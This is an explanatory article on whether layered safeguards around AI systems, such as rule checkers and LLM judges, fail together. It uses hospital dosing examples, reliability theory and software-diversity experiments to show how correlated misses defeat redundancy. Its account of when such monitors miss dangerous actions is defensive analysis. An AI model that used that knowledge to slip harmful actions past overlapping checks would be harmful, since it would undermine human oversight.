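# Do Layered AI Components Fail Independently or Together?

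## What it means for layers to fail independently

Many AI systems combine several *layers*, components that can each produce, supply or check an answer or an action. A learned layer is a trained model, such as one that writes an answer. A retrieved layer is a document search that supplies the model with material. A symbolic layer is a set of explicit rules or logic that a computer executes exactly, such as rules that block answers that break a stated condition. Designers stack layers partly for safety, expecting that when one fails another will still work. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, includes the assumption of independence in its glossary entry for the term: "multiple layers of independent safeguards".

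Two layers fail independently on a population of cases if knowing that one failed on a case doesn't change the chance that the other fails on it. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. Layering is attractive because this product shrinks quickly as layers with low failure rates are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

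### A dosing assistant

Take an imaginary hospital whose staff put questions about medicine doses to an AI assistant with three parts.

The retriever searches the hospital's dosing guidelines and returns the few passages that best match the question. It fails when it returns the page for the wrong drug, or last year's edition of the right page. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, uses the question and those passages to write a draft answer. It fails when it misreads a passage or makes up a dose. The rule checker then extracts the drug and dose from the draft, without interpreting the question, and blocks the draft if the dose exceeds the maximum listed in a table. It fails when, for example, the draft says "half a gram" but the checker only recognizes doses written like "500 mg", so it finds no dose to compare.

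### Series and redundant arrangements

The retriever and the model are *series layers*, meaning that a failure in either can spoil the answer. (This ignores the fact that a real model can sometimes give the right dose from its training, without the passage.) If each works 90% of the time and they fail independently, both work 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so adding series layers makes a system less reliable than its parts.

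The hospital could add a second check, an LLM judge, which is another language model that reads each draft and passes or blocks it. For dangerous drafts, the rule checker and the judge are *redundant layers*, because a dangerous draft reaches a nurse only if both miss it. If each misses 10% of dangerous drafts, and they miss independently, then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous drafts get past both. This 1% is the joint failure rate, the share of cases on which all the layers in question fail.

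The same arithmetic justifies the checks around AI agents, programs that act through software tools and can, for example, delete a database. In the test cases of *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a rule layer of text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and one LLM judge missed 10.5%. If the two fail independently, together they should miss about 1.4%.

Whether two layers are redundant or in series depends on the type of failure being counted. The hospital's two checks are redundant against dangerous drafts, but they are in series for false alarms, because a good draft gets through only if both checks pass it. If each check wrongly blocks 10% of good drafts, and they do so independently, together they block 19%. Yang counts misses and false alarms separately for this reason.

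### The identity for two layers

How far off is the product rule when failures are not independent? For two layers there is an exact answer. Score both checks on the same cases. Let $F_1$ be 1 when the rule checker misses a case and 0 when it catches it, and let $F_2$ do the same for the judge. The averages of these indicators are the two miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $F_1F_2$ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint failure rate, and subtracting $p_1p_2$ from that average gives the covariance of the two indicators. An indicator with average $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the *error correlation*, phi, which is just the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to zeros and ones. Rearranged:

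$$\text{joint failure rate} = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity for pairs of language models that judge the same claims. The identity is exact, whatever the reason for the overlap. When phi is 0, the second term is also 0 and the product rule is exact.

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$ and phi = 0.4, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036. The joint failure rate is 4.6%, not 1%. It helps to see where the cases go:

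| Out of 1,000 dangerous drafts | phi = 0 | phi = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks miss | 10 | 46 |
| Only the rule checker misses | 90 | 54 |
| Only the judge misses | 90 | 54 |
| Neither misses | 810 | 846 |

Each check misses 100 drafts in both columns, so testing the checks one at a time can't distinguish the columns. But in the right-hand column, the judge misses 46% of the drafts that the rule checker misses.

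A phi of 0.4 is a reasonable choice. Yang found a median phi of 0.43 between pairs of LLM judges, counting an escalation to a human as a miss, and a median close to zero between the rule layer and a judge.

If phi stays fixed, the product rule underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor as the layers become more reliable. When phi is 0.4 and each check misses 1% of dangerous drafts, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, while the identity gives 0.41%, about 40 times as much. At a miss rate of 0.1% each, the ratio is about 400. When $p$ is small, the joint rate is roughly phi times $p$, so cutting both layers' miss rates tenfold cuts the joint rate only about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold predicted by the product rule.

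### Why the same correlation helps a series system

Positive correlation concentrates failures in fewer cases. The table shows this if its rows stand for the retriever and the model. Under independence, at least one of them fails on 190 questions in 1,000. With phi at 0.4, that falls to 154, so the chain works 84.6% of the time, compared with 81% under the product rule. The chain works more often because a model failure does no further harm on a question where the retriever has already failed.

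*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a numerical example based on a real pipeline, in which a language model first sorts network traffic into categories and then identifies the variant of an attack. Failures at the two stages had an average correlation of 0.298. If each stage fails 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 8.33% with that correlation, compared with 9.75% if failures were independent. The chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.67%, which is 6.7 times as high. Li calculated this increase but did not build a redundant version of the pipeline to test it.

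Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) show in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that when two components are positively correlated, the product rule underestimates the reliability of a series system, which needs both to work, and overestimates the reliability of a redundant system, which needs only one. The second error is dangerous because people rely on the rule to judge whether redundancy makes a system safe.

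With three or more layers, knowing phi for every pair is not enough to determine how often all the layers fail together. Li constructs two situations in which three layers each fail half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. All three fail together on 4% of cases in one situation and 27% in the other, compared with 12.5% if the layers were independent. An auditor who measured only pairs could not tell the two situations apart.

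### When nobody has measured phi

This is the usual situation, in AI and elsewhere. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to calculate a system's chance of failure from its components' chances, and *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes assuming independence as the most common way to do this. Engineers often lack better information. Failure records tend to cover one component at a time, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out, and data on joint failures are sparse because joint failures are rare.

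The separate failure rates still confine the joint rate to a range, known as the Fréchet limits:

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; \text{joint failure rate} \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

The upper limit holds because two layers cannot both fail more often than the better one fails. The lower limit is zero unless the failure rates add up to more than 100%. For example, two checks that each miss 60% of cases must both miss at least 20% of them, because their miss rates add up to 120%.

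The hospital's two checks could both fail on anywhere from 0 to 10% of cases, and at 10% the second check adds nothing. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both would fail on 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, but they could both fail on as many as 5%, ten times more, with no change in either model's accuracy. Phi in that example cannot exceed about 0.69, because a layer that fails on 10% of cases must fail on some where the 5% layer succeeds. When two layers have different error rates, a moderate phi can therefore mean that the less accurate layer fails on nearly every case where the other one fails.

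Series systems have limits of the same kind, and these can be too wide to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that a chain of four series components that each work 75% of the time has a guaranteed minimum reliability of zero. The product rule would give 32%, and the maximum is 75%.

### Common causes and diversity

The most direct source of correlation between layer failures is a *common-cause failure*, in which several layers fail through one shared cause. *Common cause failures* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines these as failures of several items "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another" and notes that the potential for them makes redundancy less effective. "Common-mode failure" is often used as a synonym, although Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024) now reserves that term for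 items that fail in the same way, whether or not the causes are the same.

The *Common Cause Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, gives a stricter definition, which requires that the failures not be consequences of each other. This excludes propagation, as when a retriever returns the wrong page and a model copies the wrong dose from it. A rule checker and a judge that both rely on the same faulty table of maximum doses do have a common cause. Both patterns raise phi, but they need different repairs.

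The shared cause of failure can be a mistaken assumption. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026) recounts in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the flow was well above that of the largest incident an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. Any two safeguards sized using that analysis would have shared its error, even if their hardware was different.

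Designers try to prevent such overlaps through *diversity*, which means deliberately making layers differ in method, data, maker or inputs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, describes defence in depth as "not simple duplication". It recommends basing safeguards on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or one faulty learned component cannot defeat all of them.

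Diversity is meant to lower the joint failure rate, but a more diverse pair can have a higher one. Suppose the hospital replaces its judge with a very different check whose misses are uncorrelated with the rule checker's, but which misses half of all dangerous drafts. The joint failure rate becomes 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, slightly worse than the 4.6% of the correlated pair. Removing every shared part also doesn't guarantee a phi of zero, because some drafts are harder than others for any checker. The difficulty function makes this pattern precise by giving, for each input, the chance that a randomly chosen component of a given kind fails on it.

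### Independence before and after a shift

Phi describes two layers on a particular population of cases, so it can change when the population changes, even if the layers stay the same. A *shift* is a change in inputs or conditions from those the designers used to build and test the layers.

Suppose the hospital's rule checker and its judge both use the same table of maximum doses. While the table is correct, their misses are unrelated, because the checker fails on odd phrasing and the judge makes arithmetic mistakes. Testers correctly measure a phi of zero. Then a manufacturer halves the maximum dose of one drug, and nobody updates the hospital's documents. The retriever returns the old guideline, the model accurately copies the old dose, the rule checker finds it within the limit, and the judge approves it.

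Suppose such drafts make up 5% of all dangerous drafts after the change. Out of 1,000 dangerous drafts, both checks miss all 50 of these and about 10 of the other 950, so the joint failure rate rises from 1% to about 6%. Each check's own miss rate rises only from 10% to 14.5%, which someone watching the two separately might well attribute to normal monthly variation. Testing on the earlier questions could not have exposed the problem, because the shared table had never been wrong before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly defines common-cause failure in nuclear plants' digital control systems as the failure of two or more components together when a single specific event triggers a systematic fault, and a shift can be such an event.

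In measured systems, both the layers' separate miss rates and the correlation between their misses change with the test cases. Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked across all the test cases. Even with no attacker involved, it missed 52.9% on a set covering areas such as cloud credentials and software supply chains, which its default rules did not target. On a third-party set, every layer missed most cases, and for pairs of the rule layer and a judge, the misses fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Because these comparisons use different collections of cases rather than controlled changes to one, difficulty and subject matter vary together.

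In Li's system, each stage outputs a set of possible labels, calibrated to leave out the true label at most about 10% of the time. When Li ran classifiers tuned on one dataset on real traffic from another, the sets left out the true label every time in all 12 combinations tested. This happened even in a combination where the classifier's single best guess was right 78% of the time. A redundant layer that always fails adds no protection, so the joint failure rate equals the other layer's failure rate.

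This matters most for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They quote the established definition, which requires a system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". They object that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to deploy, when they should cover the system from early design to retirement.

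The objection is strong for redundancy, because a shift can happen long after deployment. Bhardwaj and colleagues explicitly limit any certificate of reliability to a particular mix of tasks, set of model versions and way of connecting the components. If the hospital installs a new language model, or opens the assistant to its children's ward, the old joint failure rate no longer counts as evidence. Someone has to measure it again, and establishing a very small joint rate requires a great many test cases.

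## Theory: why separately built components share failures

Early advocates of diverse software hoped that if separate teams wrote programs to the same specification without talking to one another, the programs would fail independently. Engineers could then multiply the programs' failure rates without measuring whether the failures were related. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace part of the trouble to the word "independent", which people used both for how the teams worked and for when their programs failed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that having teams work independently doesn't make their programs fail independently. The algebra in their short proof applies equally well to trained models and rule layers.

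### The difficulty function

Teams given the same task could write many different programs, some more likely than others. For an input $x$, the difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a program drawn at random from this population fails on $x$. Difficulty depends on how people build the programs as well as on the input, because a different programming language or testing routine changes which programs they are likely to write.

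Programs written by two teams that never communicate are modeled as two independent random draws. On any single input $x$, each program fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and the product rule holds exactly, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$.

In use, though, a system meets many inputs. Let $X$ be an input drawn at random from those it meets. A random program's overall failure rate is the average difficulty, $E[\theta(X)]$, and the joint failure rate of two programs is the average of the squared difficulty. The variance of any quantity is its average square minus the square of its average, so

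$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = E[\theta(X)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

The first term is the product rule. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if difficulty is the same on almost every input. Eckhardt and Lee prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for failures to be independent with any number of versions, and they consider it unlikely to hold in most applications. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs soon supported their analysis.

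The intuition is that a failure is evidence about the input. If the first program fails, the input is probably one of the hard ones, and that raises the chance that the second program fails too:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = E[\theta(X)] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))}{E[\theta(X)]}$$

Programs share failures because some inputs are harder than others, not because inputs are hard on average. Programs with a 50% chance of failing on every input would be terrible, but they would fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues work through a toy case in which difficulty is uneven. Every possible program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and on the rest, the chance that a random program fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the input. Overall, a random program fails 0.58% of the time. Under the product rule, a random pair would fail together 0.0034% of the time,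 but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

It is also optimistic to assume separate random draws. If both teams work from the same ambiguous specification, or two language models learn from the same inaccurate documents, their failures will be more correlated than uneven difficulty alone would make them.

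The result concerns the average over all the pairs that two teams might produce, so a particular pair can do better. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs have a negative phi, but Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads in two tosses of a coin, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. The identity with phi in the previous section describes a finished pair, whereas their equation gives the joint failure rate to expect before anyone has chosen the pair.

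Most projects also cannot calculate the variance, because estimating $\theta(x)$ for even one input requires many separately built programs and a real project has two or three. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* therefore treats the model as essentially conceptual. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen measured difficulty in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, but they had over six thousand programs written to a common specification. For language models used as judges, Yang's estimates of the share of correlation due to difficulty ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on the method and the definition of a miss.

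The programs in this model are deterministic, so a program that fails on an input always fails on it. Many AI components are not deterministic. For example, a language model that picks its words partly at random can get a question wrong one time and right the next. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) covers such cases by extending a model that Hughes developed for hardware such as pumps. Each component has its own chance of failing in each environment, and the difficulty of an environment is the average of those chances. The equation for the joint failure rate is the same. Two pumps that fail independently within each environment still tend to fail together, because some environments are harder on every pump.

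### Changing the mix of inputs

Suppose the imaginary hospital asks two teams to write dose checkers separately. Dangerous drafts state either a plain dose or a dose per kilogram of body weight. A randomly chosen checker misses 1% of the plain-dose drafts and 50% of the per-kilogram drafts, which are the hard kind. On the adult wards, 10% of dangerous drafts are hard. When the hospital opens the assistant to its children's ward, that share rises to 50%.

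Before the change, the average difficulty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. The joint rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, about seven times the 0.0035 that the product rule gives. After the change, the joint rate is 0.125. The table also includes the two extremes for comparison.

| Share of hard drafts | Each checker misses | Both miss | Product rule | phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 |
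| 10% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0.35% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 6.5% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The rows differ only in their mix of drafts. The checkers are the same, each draft is as hard as before, and the two checkers still fail independently on each one. A designer who multiplied the miss rates from the adult wards to estimate how often both checkers miss would be wrong by a factor of about 36 after the children's ward joined.

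The top row is the most worrying. If the testers had used only plain doses, they would have found a phi of zero and a joint miss rate of one in ten thousand, both correct for those drafts. But making a tenth of the drafts hard multiplies the joint rate by 250.

Phi is also a poor indicator of this kind of shift. It falls slightly when the children's ward joins, although the joint miss rate rises fivefold. If every draft were hard, phi would return to zero and a quarter of all dangerous drafts would get past both checkers. When failures are independent, multiplying the checkers' miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate, but that rate can still be far too high for safety.

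Majority voting among several versions is also less reliable than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, where no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. An engineer would need 17 versions to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

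Majority voting lowers the failure rate on inputs that most programs get right, but raises it on inputs that most get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a single randomly chosen program fails 60% of the time, a majority vote of three fails 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five fails 68.3% of the time.

### Two methods with different weaknesses

So far both components have come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each come from a different one, as when managers require two teams to use different languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function. On a given input, a random component built by method A and a random component built by method B both fail with probability $\theta_A(x)\theta_B(x)$. Averaging over inputs gives

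$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

When the two difficulty functions are identical, the covariance is the variance from before. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the pair fails together less often than the product rule predicts.

This is the best theoretical case for combining learned and symbolic layers. Suppose the hospital pairs a rule checker with an LLM judge. Odd phrasing defeats only the rules, and awkward arithmetic defeats only the judge.

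| Kind of dangerous draft | Share of drafts | Rule checker misses | Judge misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Odd phrasing | 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Awkward arithmetic | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

Each check misses 5.9% of drafts overall, the same rate as each of the two separately written checkers on the adult wards. On those wards, 2.5% of drafts got past both checkers. Here, 0.11% get past both checks, less than a third of the rate the product rule predicts.

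This advantage depends on the mix of drafts. Suppose a new kind of draft, hard for both checks, replaces some of the plain drafts and makes up a tenth of the total. These drafts might concern a drug whose new limit is missing from the documents that both checks rely on, so that each check misses half of them. Each check's miss rate less than doubles, from 5.9% to 10.8%, but the joint miss rate rises 24-fold, to 2.6%, and the covariance becomes positive.

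Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found one in experimental data, but researchers had deliberately planted errors in the programs, and the calculation required 13 programs built by one method and 29 by the other. Yang's median phi of nearly zero between a rule layer and a judge is encouraging for mixed pairs, but it is far from sufficient to show that the two components' weaknesses are opposite or would remain so.

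Simple algebra supports the weaker claim that a mixed pair's expected joint failure rate can't exceed the average of the rates for two A components and two B components, because $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative. So if the hospital can't tell which method is better, mixing them is sensible. If it knows that A is much better, two A components may still beat a mixed pair, since B may fail too often on the inputs where A fails. Littlewood and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which two methods that are each inferior on their own make the best pair because their weaknesses differ so much.

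Whether using different methods improves reliability depends on how the components are combined. When one working component is enough, and all the methods are otherwise equally good, Littlewood and Miller show that spreading components evenly across the available methods is best. With five components and three methods, a split of two, two and one beats three, one and one. No such simple rule exists for a majority vote among three components. Three methods can be equally reliable on average, yet a vote among one component from each can be less reliable than a vote among three components built by just one of the methods.

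Giving components different inputs doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Nuclear engineers often have one protection channel read temperature and another read pressure. This is a good defence against a broken sensor, but the programmers of both channels can still misjudge the same unusual reactor condition. Littlewood and colleagues therefore want positive evidence before anyone claims that failures in such designs have a low correlation. The same caution seems right for an AI stack in which one layer reads a document and another reads a database.

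### The beta factor

Engineers who assess redundant hardware often use a shortcut that requires no difficulty function. They call each redundant component a channel, and they assume that a fixed share of a channel's failures, the beta factor, comes from causes that disable the other channels too. For two channels that each fail with a small probability $p$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

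If $p$ = 0.001 and beta = 0.05, each channel fails about 1,000 times in a million uses. Fifty of those failures come from shared causes and make both channels fail. The other 950 have separate causes and coincide with the other channel's separate failures about once. That makes about 51 joint failures, compared with one under the product rule.

For small $p$, beta plays nearly the same role as phi, so if beta stays fixed, making both channels ten times as reliable still cuts the joint failure rate only about tenfold.

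A beta of 0.05 is on the optimistic side of the published range. Littlewood cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 from a 1981 study of hardware. With $p$ still at 0.001, a second channel would then cut failures by a factor of 2.5 to 14, whereas the product rule predicts a factor of 1,000. The same study considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in a thousand uses. Each component could fail up to 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time after allowing for common causes.

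The weak point is the assumption that beta stays constant. This holds if better testing removes shared and separate faults at the same rate, but Littlewood points out that shared faults may be different in kind and harder to remove. In that case beta rises as the channels improve, and the system's reliability improves less than the formula suggests. He found little hard evidence either way.

Another reason to doubt an estimate of beta is that the mix of drafts can change. With the two separately written dose checkers, the chance that the second misses a draft that the first has missed is 1% when all drafts are plain, 43% when a tenth are hard, and 49% when half are. An engineer who estimated beta from plain drafts would have been badly wrong about the adult wards. Although an estimate applies only to the conditions it came from, the beta factor is still a better default than the product rule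 because it requires someone to put a number on shared failures.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which the two channels' probabilities can validly be multiplied, provided that one of them isn't a failure rate.

The idea came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that the software had no faults. The system was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands, which are occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and either system can shut the reactor down alone. An engineer might argue that a system that simple has no design faults at all, and estimate the probability that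 this claim is wrong.

Let $p_A$ be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a random demand. Let $p_B$ be the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. (Littlewood and Rushby set hardware breakdowns aside.) If B is perfect, the system can't fail, so it fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. The chance of a system failure is therefore at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect, and it equals that chance in the worst case, where an imperfect B fails every time A does.

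Those two events are independent once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known. Whether B contains a flaw is a fixed fact about B, the same on easy demands as on hard ones, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. Therefore

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

This bound holds even when difficulty is uneven, because the worst-case assumption already allows an imperfect B to fail whenever A does. With $p_A$ = 0.001 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the bound is one in 100,000.

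The 1% is the probability that channel B is imperfect, not the share of demands on which it fails. Suppose a hundred hospitals or power stations had simple channels of the same quality of design and checking. On average, 99 of those channels would be perfect, and their systems would never fail. The remaining system may fail as often as channel A does, once in a thousand demands. The bound is an average over all hundred systems, and no operator knows whether its own simple channel is perfect.

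In practice, assessors don't know $p_A$ and $p_B$ either, and their doubts about the two can be linked. If A fails a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the safety requirements, and then doubt B too because its developers worked from the same requirements. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability $C$ that some shared problem defeats both channels. With $C$ at 10⁻⁵ and $p_A$ and $p_B$ as before, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved A and B until $p_A$ and $p_B$ were each 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

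*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, also addresses linked doubts. Littlewood and Rushby describe Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which doesn't require the doubts to be independent. Under this rule, an assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in a hundred million demands.

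A shared problem of this kind stopped two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The tanks that fed the engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. Both had faults, and the one rated healthier couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The control and the backup warning failed together because both depended on the same mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer.

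### What "perfect" assumes

In this argument, a perfect channel is one that never violates the critical safety requirements, as they should have been written. This is stronger than having a valid proof of correctness, because a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification, which can be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby accept a proof as evidence for perfection, to be weighed against doubts about the specification and the tools that checked the proof. They suggest values of $p_B$ between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, but admit that nobody has experience estimating such a number.

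A single observed failure rules out perfection with certainty. The hospital's rule checker misses "half a gram", so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is no better than channel A's own failure rate. The same is true of the rule layer that Yang tested. Lists of text patterns may be useful layers, but this argument cannot be used to show that. A better candidate would be a limiter on an infusion pump that stops delivery above a fixed rate, whatever the assistant has written. It checks one physical quantity, and its logic is short enough for someone to verify completely.

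Logic can be verified and still rest on a wrong assumption. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor checked one of the Airbus A300's internal data links for corrupted data. Its designers had decided that a roll rate above 40 degrees per second was physically implausible and must indicate a fault. But the aircraft was in a series of stalls and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

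Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did what its specification required. The fault lay in using roll rate as a sign of bad data. Such a sign tracks the real danger better in some cases than in others, so they argue that it needs its own failure rate and shouldn't be called "perfect." This brings back the difficulty that the argument had avoided, because the other channel may well be likely to fail in the same situations where the rule is a poor guide to danger.

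A possibly perfect channel has an advantage under some shifts. If a proof covers every input, a change in how often each input occurs can't make the channel imperfect, but it can alter phi, beta and the covariance. Evidence from testing is less reliable after such a change, because the old conditions may never have produced the inputs on which the channel fails.

A proof about the old limit doesn't help when the shift changes what counts as safe. Suppose engineers have proved that the pump limiter never allows more than 10 mg an hour, and new research then halves the safe maximum for one drug. The proof still holds, but the limiter now permits a dangerous dose. Under the new maximum, $p_B$ has gone from 0.01 to 1. The bound on the system's failure rate is then the assistant's failure rate under the new guidance, which will also have risen if the assistant's documents are out of date.

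## Experiments with separately written programs and agents

Separately built components share failures because some inputs are harder than others, but theory alone can't predict how many failures they will share. Researchers have measured this by having people or AI agents write many programs for the same task, running all the programs on the same inputs, and counting how often they fail together.

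### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. They asked each of 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

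The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 outputs on each input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

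Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Knight and Leveson used the programs' failure rates to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input if failures were independent. The expected count was about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyzes the data. The actual count was 1,255. The standard deviation under independence is about 11, so the actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher than expected.

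Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. The same faults turned up at both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. Independent programs with the same failure rates would probably have shared no failures. Phi for this pair is about 0.59, the highest value their failure rates allow.

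About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of those cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures were on inputs where the first program also failed.

Programs can also share a mistake but not often fail together because of it. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it caused two or more programs to fail on the same input only eight times.

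### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They called the experiment's programming process casual, its acceptance tests too few and its task too small. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. In their own data, apparently unrelated faults in different parts of two programs had caused failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the group's 64-page specification dictated algorithms and data structures, which gave the programmers less freedom to design their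 programs differently.

This is one side's account of a bitter argument, but a later experiment supports it. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied programs from a NASA project in which students at four universities had used a method close to the UCLA group's. The researchers included both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly. Knight and Leveson report that this team also found that failures were not independent.

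Majority voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never said that N-version programming was useless. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on about one.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

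In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI agents that write, run and repair programs. They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of these attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Most of the others produced no usable program or one that crashed immediately.

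The table compares the two experiments. Each used a million random inputs, and the two rows on independence come from the programs' separate failure rates.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
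| Average failures of a majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting cut their failures only threefold, compared with about 17-fold for the students' programs.

The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many shared failures as independence predicts, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The agents' lower ratio is misleading because one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the expected overlap. Among the 13 Pascal programs, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, while independence predicts fewer than three.

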